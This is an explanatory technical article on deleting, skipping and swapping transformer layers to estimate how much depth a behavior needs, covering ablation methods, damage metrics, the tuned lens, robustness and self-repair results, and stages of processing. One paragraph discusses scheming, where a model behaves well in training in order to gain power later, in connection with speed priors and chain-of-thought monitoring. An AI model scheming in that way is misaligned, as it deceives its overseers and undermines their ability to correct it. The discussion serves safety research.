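# Layer deletion and layer skipping as estimates of the depth a behavior needs

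## What a layer does, how it is deleted, and what "needed depth" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all of them are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same general design. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, and Qwen3.8-27B has 64. Every token passes through every layer in the same order.

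Layer deletion means running a trained model with one of its layers removed and comparing its predictions with those of the intact model. Andreas Veit and colleagues did this to image-recognition networks in 2016. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers, and found that only the first layer was crucial (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023).

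Engineers delete layers so that models take less compute to run, and interpretability researchers delete them to find out what each one does. These experiments also seem to offer an estimate of how much depth a behavior needs, namely the number of layers left when the behavior disappears. Whether that number means anything depends on how the layers work together, what the experimenter puts in place of a deleted layer, and what "need" means.

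### The residual stream

At each token position the model carries a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Pythia 6.9B). Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token at that position, and each layer makes two additions to it. The attention step gathers information from the current position and the ones before it. The feed-forward step, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole update of layer l as

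h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the stream that enters the layer, a(l) is the attention output, computed from Norm(h(l)), and m(l) is the MLP output, computed from Norm(h(l) + a(l)). Norm, short for normalization, rescales a vector to a standard size. It applies only to the copy that each step takes as input, so the stream itself is not rescaled and generally grows from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

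A layer only adds to the stream, so its contribution is h(l+1) − h(l), and the final stream equals the embedding plus the sum of all contributions. This is why deletion is feasible. Veit and colleagues found that image networks without such skip connections did not tolerate the loss of a layer. But each contribution depends on the stream that earlier layers have shaped, so deleting a layer removes its own contribution and also changes the contributions of later layers that used its output.

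A toy network without normalization shows both effects. Its stream consists of two numbers and is (2, 1) after layer 1. Layer 2 always adds (0, 1), and layer 3 doubles the second coordinate by adding a copy of it. In the intact network, the stream goes from (2, 1) to (2, 2) and then to (2, 4). Without layer 2, layer 3 receives (2, 1) and produces (2, 2), so the second coordinate ends up 2 lower. Half of that loss is direct, because layer 2 no longer adds its 1. The other half comes through layer 3, which adds 1 instead of 2.

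Normalization adds another way for a deletion to cause damage, because removing one contribution changes the relative weight of all the others. If the toy network divides its final vector by its length before the output step, the intact result is roughly (0.45, 0.89), and the result without layer 2 is roughly (0.71, 0.71). The first coordinate rises by more than half, although neither layer 2 nor layer 3 writes to it.

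### Deleting, replacing and reordering

To delete layer s, an experimenter sets h(s+1) equal to h(s) and lets all later layers compute as usual on the altered stream. Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once intact and once with a layer skipped, and measured the relative change in each later layer's contribution. In the toy network, deleting layer 2 cuts the contribution of layer 3 from 2 to 1, a relative change of 0.5. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts because some late layers might matter only in rare cases that need deep computation, which an average would hide. They also ran a local version of the test, subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer without carrying the change any further. This picks out pairs of layers where one builds directly on the other.

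A deletion curve plots the damage from deleting each layer, one at a time, against the layer's position. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, produced such curves for GPT-2 and Pythia models, testing them on one million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text that Pythia was trained on.

Deletion replaces the layer's output with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a model. The rest of the network may have come to rely on a layer's average output as a fixed offset. In that case, as Belrose and colleagues explain, setting the output to zero can push the network into states it never met in training. The loss then rises sharply even if the layer carried no information about the input. The usual alternative is mean replacement, which inserts the layer's average output over a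 reference set of texts. In the toy network, layer 2 adds (0, 1) on every input, so its mean output is also (0, 1), and replacing the layer by its mean leaves the result at (2, 4). Deletion correctly shows that layer 2 accounts for half of the second coordinate, and mean replacement correctly shows that nothing the layer does depends on the input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines two further options. Resampling inserts the output that the same component produced on a different input, and optimal ablation inserts the constant that does the least damage, found by a separate optimization. Zero tends to do the most damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining performance required keeping more of a model's components when the others were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced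 with means. Lad and colleagues nonetheless chose zero for whole layers because it matched their other intervention, the layer swap.

In a layer swap, the experimenter runs layer l+1 before layer l, so a five-layer network runs in the order 1-2-4-3-5. Every layer still makes its additions, but layer 4 receives a stream without layer 3's contribution, and layer 3 receives one that already contains layer 4's. For comparison, Lad and colleagues also deleted layer 3, running the order 1-2-4-5. Swapping layers 2 and 3 of the toy network gives (2, 3), because layer 3 copies a 1 before layer 2 adds its own 1. Only the half of the loss that depended on the order remains. Comparing a swap with a deletion can therefore separate what a layer adds from what later layers do with it, at least for neighboring layers.

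Experimenters can also remove several layers together. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, call an unbroken stretch of removed layers a run. Removing the run of layers 2 and 3 from the toy network leaves (2, 1), a loss of 3. Removing either layer alone gives a loss of 2, and these two losses add up to 4 because both include the part that layer 2 contributes through layer 3. Researchers who remove runs often then repair the model, adjusting it to recover some of the lost performance. Some train the shortened model further. ReplaceMe, the repair method that Su and colleagues use, instead fits a linear map using activations recorded from the intact model. The map turns the MLP output of the last layer kept before the run into an approximation of that output plus everything the run would have added, and it is folded into that layer's existing weights.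 A repaired model is the same size as one that is only pruned, but repair also changes weights in the layers that remain, so a good score afterward is weaker evidence about what the original network needed.

Other interventions remove only part of a layer. An attention-only deletion sets a(l) to zero and keeps the MLP, while an MLP-only deletion sets the MLP's output to zero and keeps attention. An attention-only deletion measures different things in different architectures. GPT-2 runs attention first and then the MLP, so removing attention also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so removing attention leaves the output of that layer's MLP unchanged.

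Partial skipping deletes a layer at only some token positions. Csordás and colleagues picked a random position, skipped the layer there and at all earlier positions, and measured the effect only on later positions. Information moves between positions only through attention, so any damage must come from losing results the layer had stored at earlier tokens for later use. Full deletion mixes this effect with the loss of the layer's work on the token the model is currently predicting.

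### Scoring the damage

These experiments measure how much worse, or how different, the damaged model is, most commonly with perplexity. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Adding about 0.69 to the average loss doubles the perplexity, whatever its starting value. On one set of passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, Su and colleagues measured a perplexity of 13.7 for the intact Llama-3.1-8B and 32.0 for the intact Gemma-3-4B.

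Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, while Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the damaged model's predictions differ from the intact model's. If p is the intact distribution and q the damaged one, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the intact model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another word 0.2, and the damaged model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), about 0.19. A deletion that changed a model's predictions without making them worse on average would raise the KL divergence but leave the perplexity unchanged.

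Lad and colleagues report the KL divergence and the share of tokens for which the damaged model's top prediction stays the same. Csordás and colleagues mostly use the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities because it gave clearer plots. Scores from different papers can therefore seldom be compared directly, even if the shapes of their curves can be.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalization and output matrix directly to the stream after an intermediate layer, producing a prediction as if the network ended there. Belrose and colleagues show that this is equivalent to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. The logit lens is therefore also a deletion experiment, in which the deleted run extends to the top of the stack, and it has the same problem with zero. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, they found that in more than half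 of the layers the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. Even where its output is sensible, the lens is biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probabilities differed from the model's final ones by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer (a matrix and an offset) to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the final one. Its predictions had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens's. Both lenses amount to deleting all the later layers, but the tuned lens puts the trained correction in their place. The choice of lens can change the layer at which a prediction seems to be ready.

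### Why running time does not settle it

A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so for inputs of the same length, predicting the next word takes the same time whether it completes a nursery rhyme or a piece of arithmetic. A layer that contributes nothing to an answer takes as long to run as one the answer depends on heavily. Timing therefore can't show which tasks need more computation, as it can for an ordinary program. If behaviors differ in how much of the network they use, finding the difference requires examining the layers themselves, and deleting layers is the most direct way to do that.

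Knowing how much depth a behavior needs is useful in practice. Removing layers cuts both running time and memory on standard hardware, since the result is a shorter model of the same architecture. Depth also limits how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. It gets back to the lower layers when the model writes a token and the next pass reads it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that a task requiring a sufficiently long chain of steps will force a transformer to write out some of its reasoning, where people can monitor it. The length required depends on how many steps the layers can carry out in one pass.

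A more speculative reason to estimate needed depth is that it could inform arguments about whether training would produce a scheming model, one that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Such a model must use some computation to work out that it should behave well, which would count against it if training has a speed prior. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines a training process with a speed prior as one that favors programs that use less computation. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates that ten steps of such reasoning would use about 0.1% of the compute of a network with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps, though he calls the calculation hazy. Depth estimates could provide better numbers, although, as *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes of one claim of this kind, it matters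 whether training penalizes depth or running time.

### Three meanings of needed depth

The number of layers a behavior needs can mean the smallest number with which any network could do the task. In the toy example, layers 2 and 3 together turn a second coordinate x into 2x + 2. A single layer that added x + 2 would do the same, so the task needs only one layer, although this network uses two.

This quantity is closely related to a function's circuit depth in complexity theory, which is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their definition on circuit depth and also limit the circuit's size, because a huge lookup table with the right answer for every possible input can imitate any function in few steps. A definition also has to specify when a shallower model counts as equivalent to the original. In *An Operationalization of Opaque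 Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) do not count a model as equivalent if it merely matches the original's benchmark scores, for instance after distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. This rule is right for their purpose, which is to bound what a given model could be computing. Someone who cares only whether a small model can do the task would accept the distilled one.

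Nobody knows how to find this minimum for a real network, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the search to be intractable. But any network that shows the behavior gives an upper bound, and deletion can produce such networks. If a 32-layer model still shows a behavior after losing 12 layers, the remaining layers are a 20-layer network that shows it, so the minimum is at most 20. Losing the behavior proves much less, because the remaining layers were trained with the missing ones in place, and a 20-layer network trained on its own might have shown it.

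The minimum sufficient set of a particular trained network is the smallest set of its layers with which it still shows the behavior at a stated level. Deletion experiments measure something close to this, but finding the exact set is hard because a 32-layer model has more than four billion subsets of layers. Su and colleagues made an exact search possible by treating layers in pairs and removing at most six pairs, and still had to evaluate about 53,000 pruned models across four model families. The best layers to remove changed when they repaired the model afterwards, so the minimum sufficient set depends on the repair method, if any, as well as on the network.

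The choice of replacement value matters more when finding a minimum sufficient set than when deleting a single layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested this with components smaller than a layer. When it replaced the components that its method had marked as necessary for a prediction, zeros, means and resampled values gave results within seven points of one another. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros did better because they also removed the components that had pushed against the right answer, so that answer's score could end up higher than in the intact model. A minimum sufficient set found by zeroing all other layers may be too small for the same reason.

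The remaining meaning of needed depth is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the output of the one before. Layers 2 and 3 of the toy network form such a chain, because layer 3 copies a number that layer 2 has changed. If layer 3 is altered to add a copy of the first coordinate to the second, layer 2 takes the stream from (2, 1) to (2, 2), and layer 3 takes it to (2, 4). An exact result still requires both layers, but neither uses what the other has added, so they could run at the same time and the chain is one step long. Swapping the two layers reveals this difference, since the altered network gives (2, 4) in either order, but counting the layers that must stay does not.

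Measuring the chain of computation in a real network requires deciding what counts as one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalization should count as a layer, and whether attention is deeper than a simple linear operation. They settle both questions by breaking the computation down into operations on at most two numbers, so that a sum of n numbers takes about log2(n) steps. By this measure, a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of at most 9. The upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models run from 4,490 steps for the 1B model to 11,662 for the 27B model. Sheffield and colleagues, who use nearly the same definition, find that this depth correlates strongly with the number of layers across open-weight models, with some exceptions.

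Those figures are upper limits for a whole architecture and are the same for every input. The depth that one behavior uses lies below the limit, and it may differ from the size of the minimum sufficient set of layers. For example, a network might reach an answer through a chain of five layers and also have a two-layer shortcut to the same answer. Deleting layers would show that the damaged network can reach the answer with two, but the intact network may use all five.

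## Why most single layers can be deleted with little damage

Most language models predict text almost as well after losing any one of their middle layers. Lad and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (24 or 32 layers). They also swapped each pair of neighboring layers. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions without further training, and changes near the two ends of the stack caused most of the damage.

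The June 2025 version of the study covers 16 models in five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Deletion curves for the Phi models follow the same pattern as those for GPT-2 and Pythia. The version published at NeurIPS, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports the same range of 72 to 95 percent, but now calls the four processing stages inferred from such results a hypothesis instead of a framework.

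That range cannot include the first layer, because deleting it ruins every model in the study. It also measures agreement with the intact model, and at the lower end more than a quarter of the predictions change. These differences build up when a model writes text. If each prediction independently matched the intact model's with probability 0.95, the two models would write the same 20 tokens about 36 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent at a probability of 0.72. A different continuation isn't necessarily worse, though. Lad and colleagues saw a similar trend on HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

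Swapping two neighboring layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than deleting one of them, which matches an earlier result on vision transformers. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order, but say this needs more testing.

They also compared the swapped layers' outputs in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A layer's output mostly kept its direction when the layer ran one place too early or too late. In the first half of both models, though, the output of an MLP that ran early was closer to the usual output of the layer whose place it took than to its own, as would be expected if neighbors do overlapping work. In the second half, MLPs mostly kept to their own usual output, which was nearly at right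 angles to their neighbors', so they seem to be more specialized.

In the second half of GPT-2 XL, neighboring attention steps had similar outputs, while in the second half of Pythia 1.4B their outputs were unrelated and the steps depended more on their position in the network. The two models have about the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24. Lad and colleagues suspect that the extra layers let GPT-2 XL refine its prediction in smaller, more redundant steps.

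### The first and last layers

Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability thinly over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Belrose and colleagues note that Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer exceptionally important in image networks.

Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, turning each token's vector into the encoding that all later layers work with. Without it, every later layer receives an input unlike any it received in training. The first layer's attention step also takes in earlier tokens, so their description of the layer as a function of the current token only is not quite accurate. The description does fit the first MLP in Pythia, which receives only the embedding, whereas the first MLP in GPT-2 also receives the attention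 output.

If this is correct, the damage from deleting the first layer is a poor measure of how much that layer contributes to any particular answer. Every later layer depends on the first layer's encoding, so every behavior needs the first layer. An estimate of needed depth will always include it, whether the behavior is reciting a proverb or adding two numbers.

The importance of the last layer varies more between models. Swapping the last two layers made some models, apparently the Pythia ones, about as uncertain as deleting the first layer did, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Yet when Belrose and colleagues deleted the last layer of Pythia 6.9B, perplexity barely rose.

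These results are compatible if running the last layer in the wrong place does more harm than leaving it out. After the swap, the last layer reads a stream that lacks the second-to-last layer's output, and no later layer can adjust what the second-to-last layer writes. Another difference is that Belrose and colleagues plotted loss instead of KL divergence, on an axis that had to fit the first layer's enormous loss, so a modest loss at the last layer would be hard to see.

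Other evidence suggests that the last layer does something unusual. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the stream, which describes how its numbers vary together, often changes sharply at the final layer. The logit lens failed when nostalgebraist used it to read predictions from earlier layers of the GPT-Neo models, and a version that kept the last layer worked only partly. In all 16 models that Lad and colleagues studied, MLP outputs grow toward the end of the stack, so deleting a late MLP removes a larger vector than deleting an early one.

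### Earlier experiments and newer models

A network that skips some layers during training can be expected to tolerate losing layers afterward. Stochastic depth, which Huang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2016, skips randomly chosen layers while an image network trains. Fan, Grave and Joulin applied the idea to transformers in 2019 as LayerDrop, so that users could extract a shorter model from a trained one without training it again.

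Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from ResNets, which are image classifiers with skip connections. Accuracy barely changed, even though the networks had not been trained to tolerate deletion. The main exceptions were the blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting a single layer from VGG, an older design without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance.

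In 2023, Belrose and colleagues believed that nobody had repeated the layer-deletion experiment on transformers, although others had already removed many neurons, attention heads and layers from BERT, an earlier language model, and kept most of its performance. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped layers of Llama 2 models and BERT, reordered them and ran them in parallel. Middle layers tolerated all of these changes much better than the first and last layers did. The most damaging change was replacing the middle layers with copies of a single middle layer. This result rules out the simplest explanation for why deletion does so little harm, that middle layers all do the same thing. Middle layers share an encoding, so each can work on another's output, but their outputs differ.

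The pattern also appears in protein language models, which treat a protein as a sequence of amino acids. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 of these models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in hidden ones or remove noise from a scrambled sequence. The study used partial skipping, as in the work of Csordás and colleagues, on 40 randomly chosen proteins and measured how much the later layers changed at the other positions.

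In most of the models, skipping an early layer changed later layers a lot, and skipping a late one changed them little. In the ESM2 family, this contrast was already visible at 35 million parameters and grew with size. At 15 billion parameters, a large share of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. In ESM3, by contrast, the weakest effects were in the first half. The ProGen3 models, which send each token through only some of their parameters (a mixture-of-experts design), showed the usual pattern, but it did not strengthen with size. These experiments show that weak dependence on late layers appears across quite different training objectives. They do not replicate Lad and colleagues' result, because they mainly measure effects on later layers at other positions, not the loss of accuracy in the final prediction.

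### Many short paths

Veit and colleagues explained their result by counting paths. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a signal can go through the layer or around it. A 32-layer network therefore has 2^32 paths from the embedding to the output, about 4.3 billion. The number of paths through exactly k layers is the number of ways to choose k layers out of 32, so path lengths follow the same distribution as the number of heads in 32 coin tosses, with a mean of 16. About 98 percent of the paths pass through 10 to 22 layers, and only one passes through all 32.

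In a network with 32 layers and a skip connection around each, deleting one layer removes the half of the paths that pass through it. The other 2^31 paths remain, with a mean length of 15.5 layers. A network without skip connections has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

In the toy network, whose layer 2 adds 1 to the second coordinate and whose layer 3 then doubles that coordinate, the paths can be added up by hand. The second coordinate starts at 1, and four paths lead from there to the output:

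- around both layers, which delivers the starting 1
- through layer 2 only, which delivers the 1 that layer 2 adds
- through layer 3 only, which delivers a copy of the starting 1
- through both layers, which delivers a copy of layer 2's 1

The total is 4, the intact result. Deleting layer 2 closes two of the paths and leaves 2.

This sum is correct because layer 3 is linear, so its output for two contributions together is the sum of its outputs for each. Real layers are not linear. Suppose layer 3 instead added max(0, x − 1) to the second coordinate x, a threshold of the kind that MLPs contain. Layer 2 would raise the coordinate from 1 to 2, and layer 3 would add 1, giving 3. But layer 3 would add nothing if it received only the starting 1 or only layer 2's 1. The four paths would then add up to 2, and the remaining 1 would belong to none of them, because layer 3 adds it only when both contributions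 arrive together.

Normalization and attention cause the same problem. Normalization divides by a number that depends on the whole stream, so the size of each path's contribution depends on all the others. Attention multiplies what it copies by weights it also computes from the stream. The 4.3 billion paths in a real transformer therefore do not contribute separately, so deleting a layer does not simply remove half of the contributions.

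The count also wrongly treats all paths as equally important. Veit and colleagues traced the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, through a 110-layer ResNet. Most of it came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, although most paths are longer. The count doesn't explain why some layers matter more than others. Deleting the first layer of a 32-layer model removes as many paths as deleting the fifteenth, but only deleting the first ruins the model.

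Skip connections carry the residual stream past a missing layer, so deleting a layer damages the network without disconnecting it. Lad and colleagues add that training can use these connections to build shallow sub-networks that work in parallel. They support this by showing that in GPT-2 XL, groups of neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens predict whether the next token ends in "-ing" better than single neurons do. This is evidence of overlap between neurons, and it only indirectly explains why a whole layer can be deleted.

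### Gradual refinement of one prediction

Skip connections explain how information gets past a missing layer, but not why the layers after it still work usefully. One possibility is that every layer moves the same running prediction a little closer to the final one, so deleting one removes only a small step.

Belrose and colleagues take over an argument for this that Jastrzębski and colleagues made about image networks in 2017. Let F(j) be what layer j adds to the stream, and g(j) the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that point, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If each addition is small, then approximately

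final loss = loss at layer i + the sum of F(j) · g(j) over all layers j from i onward

The dot product F(j) · g(j) is negative when layer j's addition points in a direction that lowers the loss. Training lowers the final loss, so it should push each layer's addition in such a direction. To the extent that the approximation holds, deleting layer j removes only that layer's term from the sum.

To test this, Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between F(j) and g(j) in Pythia 6.9B, on about 16 million tokens of the Pile. In every layer, the similarity was negative at least 95 percent of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but even that is far more than chance would produce between vectors of more than eight million numbers. Only 5 percent of the random vector pairs they compared at that length had a similarity below −0.0006.

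Layers tend to lower the loss, each by a little. But a cosine of 0.05 means that more than 99 percent of the squared length of a layer's output is at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the measurement does not show what that part does. The approximation also leaves out the terms in which one layer's output changes what another layer does. If those terms are large, the change in loss from deleting a layer can be quite different from that layer's term in the sum.

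Tuned lens results are consistent with this account. The lens's early predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final one, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. A correction that Belrose and colleagues trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss, which implies that neighboring layers encode information in similar ways. That would help explain why layer 16 can work on the output of layer 14 when layer 15 is missing. Similarity falls with distance, and in Pythia 12B the corrections transferred worse between layers whose residual streams had less similar covariance (a rank correlation of −0.78). The first layer fits this account badly because it mainly creates the encoding in which later layers make their predictions, rather than adjusting an existing prediction.

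Gradual refinement also does not require the layers to be interchangeable. Sun and colleagues found that copying one middle layer over the others was catastrophic, which shows that the layers make different small changes. Deleting one of them does little damage because the others still make their changes.

### Self-repair

In the explanations so far, the rest of the network behaves mostly as before when a layer is deleted. Later layers can also compensate for the loss by changing their output, which is called self-repair. Self-repair differs from redundancy, in which other layers already supplied the same information before the deletion.

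In the toy network, layer 3 fully compensates for deleting layer 2 if it adds 4 − x to the second coordinate, x. In the intact network, layer 2 raises x from 1 to 2, and layer 3 adds 2, giving 4. Without layer 2, x is still 1, so layer 3 adds 3 and the result is again 4. A deletion curve would show no damage from deleting layer 2, even though layer 2's output changes what layer 3 adds in the intact network.

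McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed the output of one attention layer in a language model on prompts that ask for a fact, another attention layer compensated. They also found late MLP layers that lower the score of the model's leading token. If such a layer lowers the score by less when the token has weaker support from earlier layers, it offsets part of the damage from a deletion.

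Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step, and tested the models on general text instead of a few chosen prompts. Self-repair appeared in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes overshot, leaving the answer with more support than before. Part of it came from small sets of neurons that changed their output. Another part came from the final normalization, which scales up what remains when the residual stream's norm shrinks and does not need any later layer to respond.

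Neither study shows how much self-repair helps models tolerate the loss of whole layers, because both removed only attention, and Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time. Deleting a whole layer also removes its MLP and usually causes a larger disturbance. Lad and colleagues mention both redundancy and self-repair as possible reasons the middle layers are robust, but their single-layer deletions cannot distinguish between the two. Removing several layers together is a better test because it can remove the layers that would have done the repairing.

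Self-repair predicts that deleting an early layer should do less damage than deleting a late one, because an early layer has many layers after it that could compensate, while the last layer has only the final normalization. The sensitivity to late changes that Lad and colleagues report is consistent with this prediction, but the nearly flat curve that Belrose and colleagues found for Pythia 6.9B does not support it. Deleting the first layer does the most damage even though it has the most layers after it, so later layers evidently cannot repair a loss that leaves them with an encoding unlike the one they were trained on.

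### Dropout during training

Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero during training, which could plausibly teach a model to work with parts missing. GPT-2 was trained with dropout. Lad and colleagues suggest that dropout and GPT-2 XL's larger number of layers may help explain why their measurements change more smoothly with depth in GPT-2 XL than in Pythia 1.4B.

A model does not need to train with dropout to tolerate losing a layer. The Pythia models trained without dropout and also tolerate the loss of middle layers. McGrath and colleagues found compensation between layers in a model trained without dropout, and Veit and colleagues' ResNets tolerated missing blocks without having trained with stochastic depth. Dropout may still make a model more tolerant, but showing that would take two models that differ only in whether they trained with dropout, and GPT-2 and Pythia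 differ in too many other ways.

LayerDrop drops whole layers during training, which exposes the network to the same kind of damage that deletion experiments later do. A flat deletion curve from a model trained this way is partly a result of the training method, so it is weaker evidence about how models use depth in general.

### Managing without a layer that the model uses

Deleting a layer may do little damage for several reasons, which have different implications for the intact model. If the layer's output duplicates what other layers supply, the intact model gains little from it. If later layers repair the damage, the intact model may have relied on the layer heavily. If every layer takes a small step toward the same prediction, the intact model uses all of them but can lose any one with little damage. A flat deletion curve is compatible with each of these explanations, and with different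 mixtures of them at different depths. Small damage therefore shows that a model can work without a layer, but not whether the intact model was using it.

Measurements inside the network can help show whether a deleted layer did little or later layers made up for its loss. Later layers must change their output to repair a deletion, so if they barely change, they are not repairing anything. The weak effects of late layers that Siji and colleagues found in protein models are therefore stronger evidence that those layers did little for later computation than a flat deletion curve would be. But partial skipping detects only changes at positions where the layer was not skipped. The layer might still have contributed to the prediction at a skipped position, with a later layer making up for its absence there.

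A deletion curve is also an average, so it can hide rare cases, which is why Csordás and colleagues kept the largest change instead. Suppose a layer is indispensable for one token in a hundred and irrelevant for the rest. Deleting it would leave about 99 percent of the top predictions unchanged, a smaller effect than any in Lad and colleagues' range, and the layer would look like one of the most expendable in the model. If those rare tokens were the answers to arithmetic problems, a deletion curve measured on ordinary text would give a badly misleading estimate of the depth arithmetic needs.

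## Stages of processing from the first layer to the last

Single-layer deletions divide the stack into a first layer that every model needs, a long middle that tolerates deletion, and an end that is sensitive to it in some models. Lad and colleagues propose a finer division into four stages, based mostly on measurements of the intact network. In the first, detokenization, early layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names. Feature engineering then builds up information about what those words mean in context. From about the middle of the stack, prediction ensembling turns this information into scores for particular next tokens. In the last few layers, residual sharpening removes information that no longer helps and settles the final probabilities.

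The proposal is an attempt to reconcile the view that each layer of a language model makes a small refinement to the same prediction with the view that particular attention heads and neurons have distinct functions. If there are stages, neighboring layers could overlap heavily in what they do while layers far apart do different things.

### Earlier evidence that layers work in order

Tenney, Das and Pavlick found an ordering of this kind in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). They used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal vectors. From earlier to later layers of BERT, the probes could first read parts of speech, then sentence structure, and then which expressions refer to the same thing. A probe shows that a layer's output contains some information, but not that the model uses it.

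The term detokenization comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trained a language model in 2022. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), their model received the word "Libertarian" as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian", and they found neurons that responded to the whole word. They concluded that the initial layers help map words made of several tokens to a single meaning. Geva and colleagues reported something similar for names such as "Beats Music" in 2023, without using the term.

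### Detokenization

To combine the pieces of a word, a model has to use attention to copy information from the earlier pieces to the last one. Lad and colleagues therefore measured how much each token attends to the tokens just before it. At each position, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier positions. In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, heads in early layers put a large share of that weight on nearby tokens, and the share on the previous five tokens declines with depth.

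They also looked for attention heads that specialize in joining the tokens of a word. Their test sequences were 16 tokens long, and in half of them the last four tokens formed a single word, such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate". In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token. The last token attended most strongly to the word's first token, a pattern that did not appear in the sequences without a four-token word.

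Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the process more directly with activation patching. This method records an internal vector while the model reads one input, inserts it while the model reads another, and checks how the result changes. In Llama2-7B, they traced the detokenization of English words to a two-step process at Layer 1. The same two steps appeared in twelve models from eight families. The steps took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode position inside the attention step, and 5 to 10 layers in models that add a learned vector for each position.

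GPT-2 models use learned position vectors, while Pythia and Llama models use rotary embeddings, so the first stage may end at quite different depths in models of similar size. Five layers are about a sixth of a 32-layer model.

The damage from deleting the first layer is poor evidence for detokenization. Lad and colleagues list catastrophic sensitivity to deletion among the signs of this stage, but they find it only in the first layer, and they say the model joins tokens right after that layer. The attention and patching results are much better evidence.

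### Feature engineering

The evidence for the second stage is that information about meaning builds up in the stream while the next-token prediction hardly improves. Lad and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In five models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

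Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer and computed the entropy of each layer's predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is 1 bit if two tokens share the probability equally, and about 15.6 bits if all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary do. The entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers. They infer that the features exist by the middle of the model but that the model has not yet turned them into a confident prediction.

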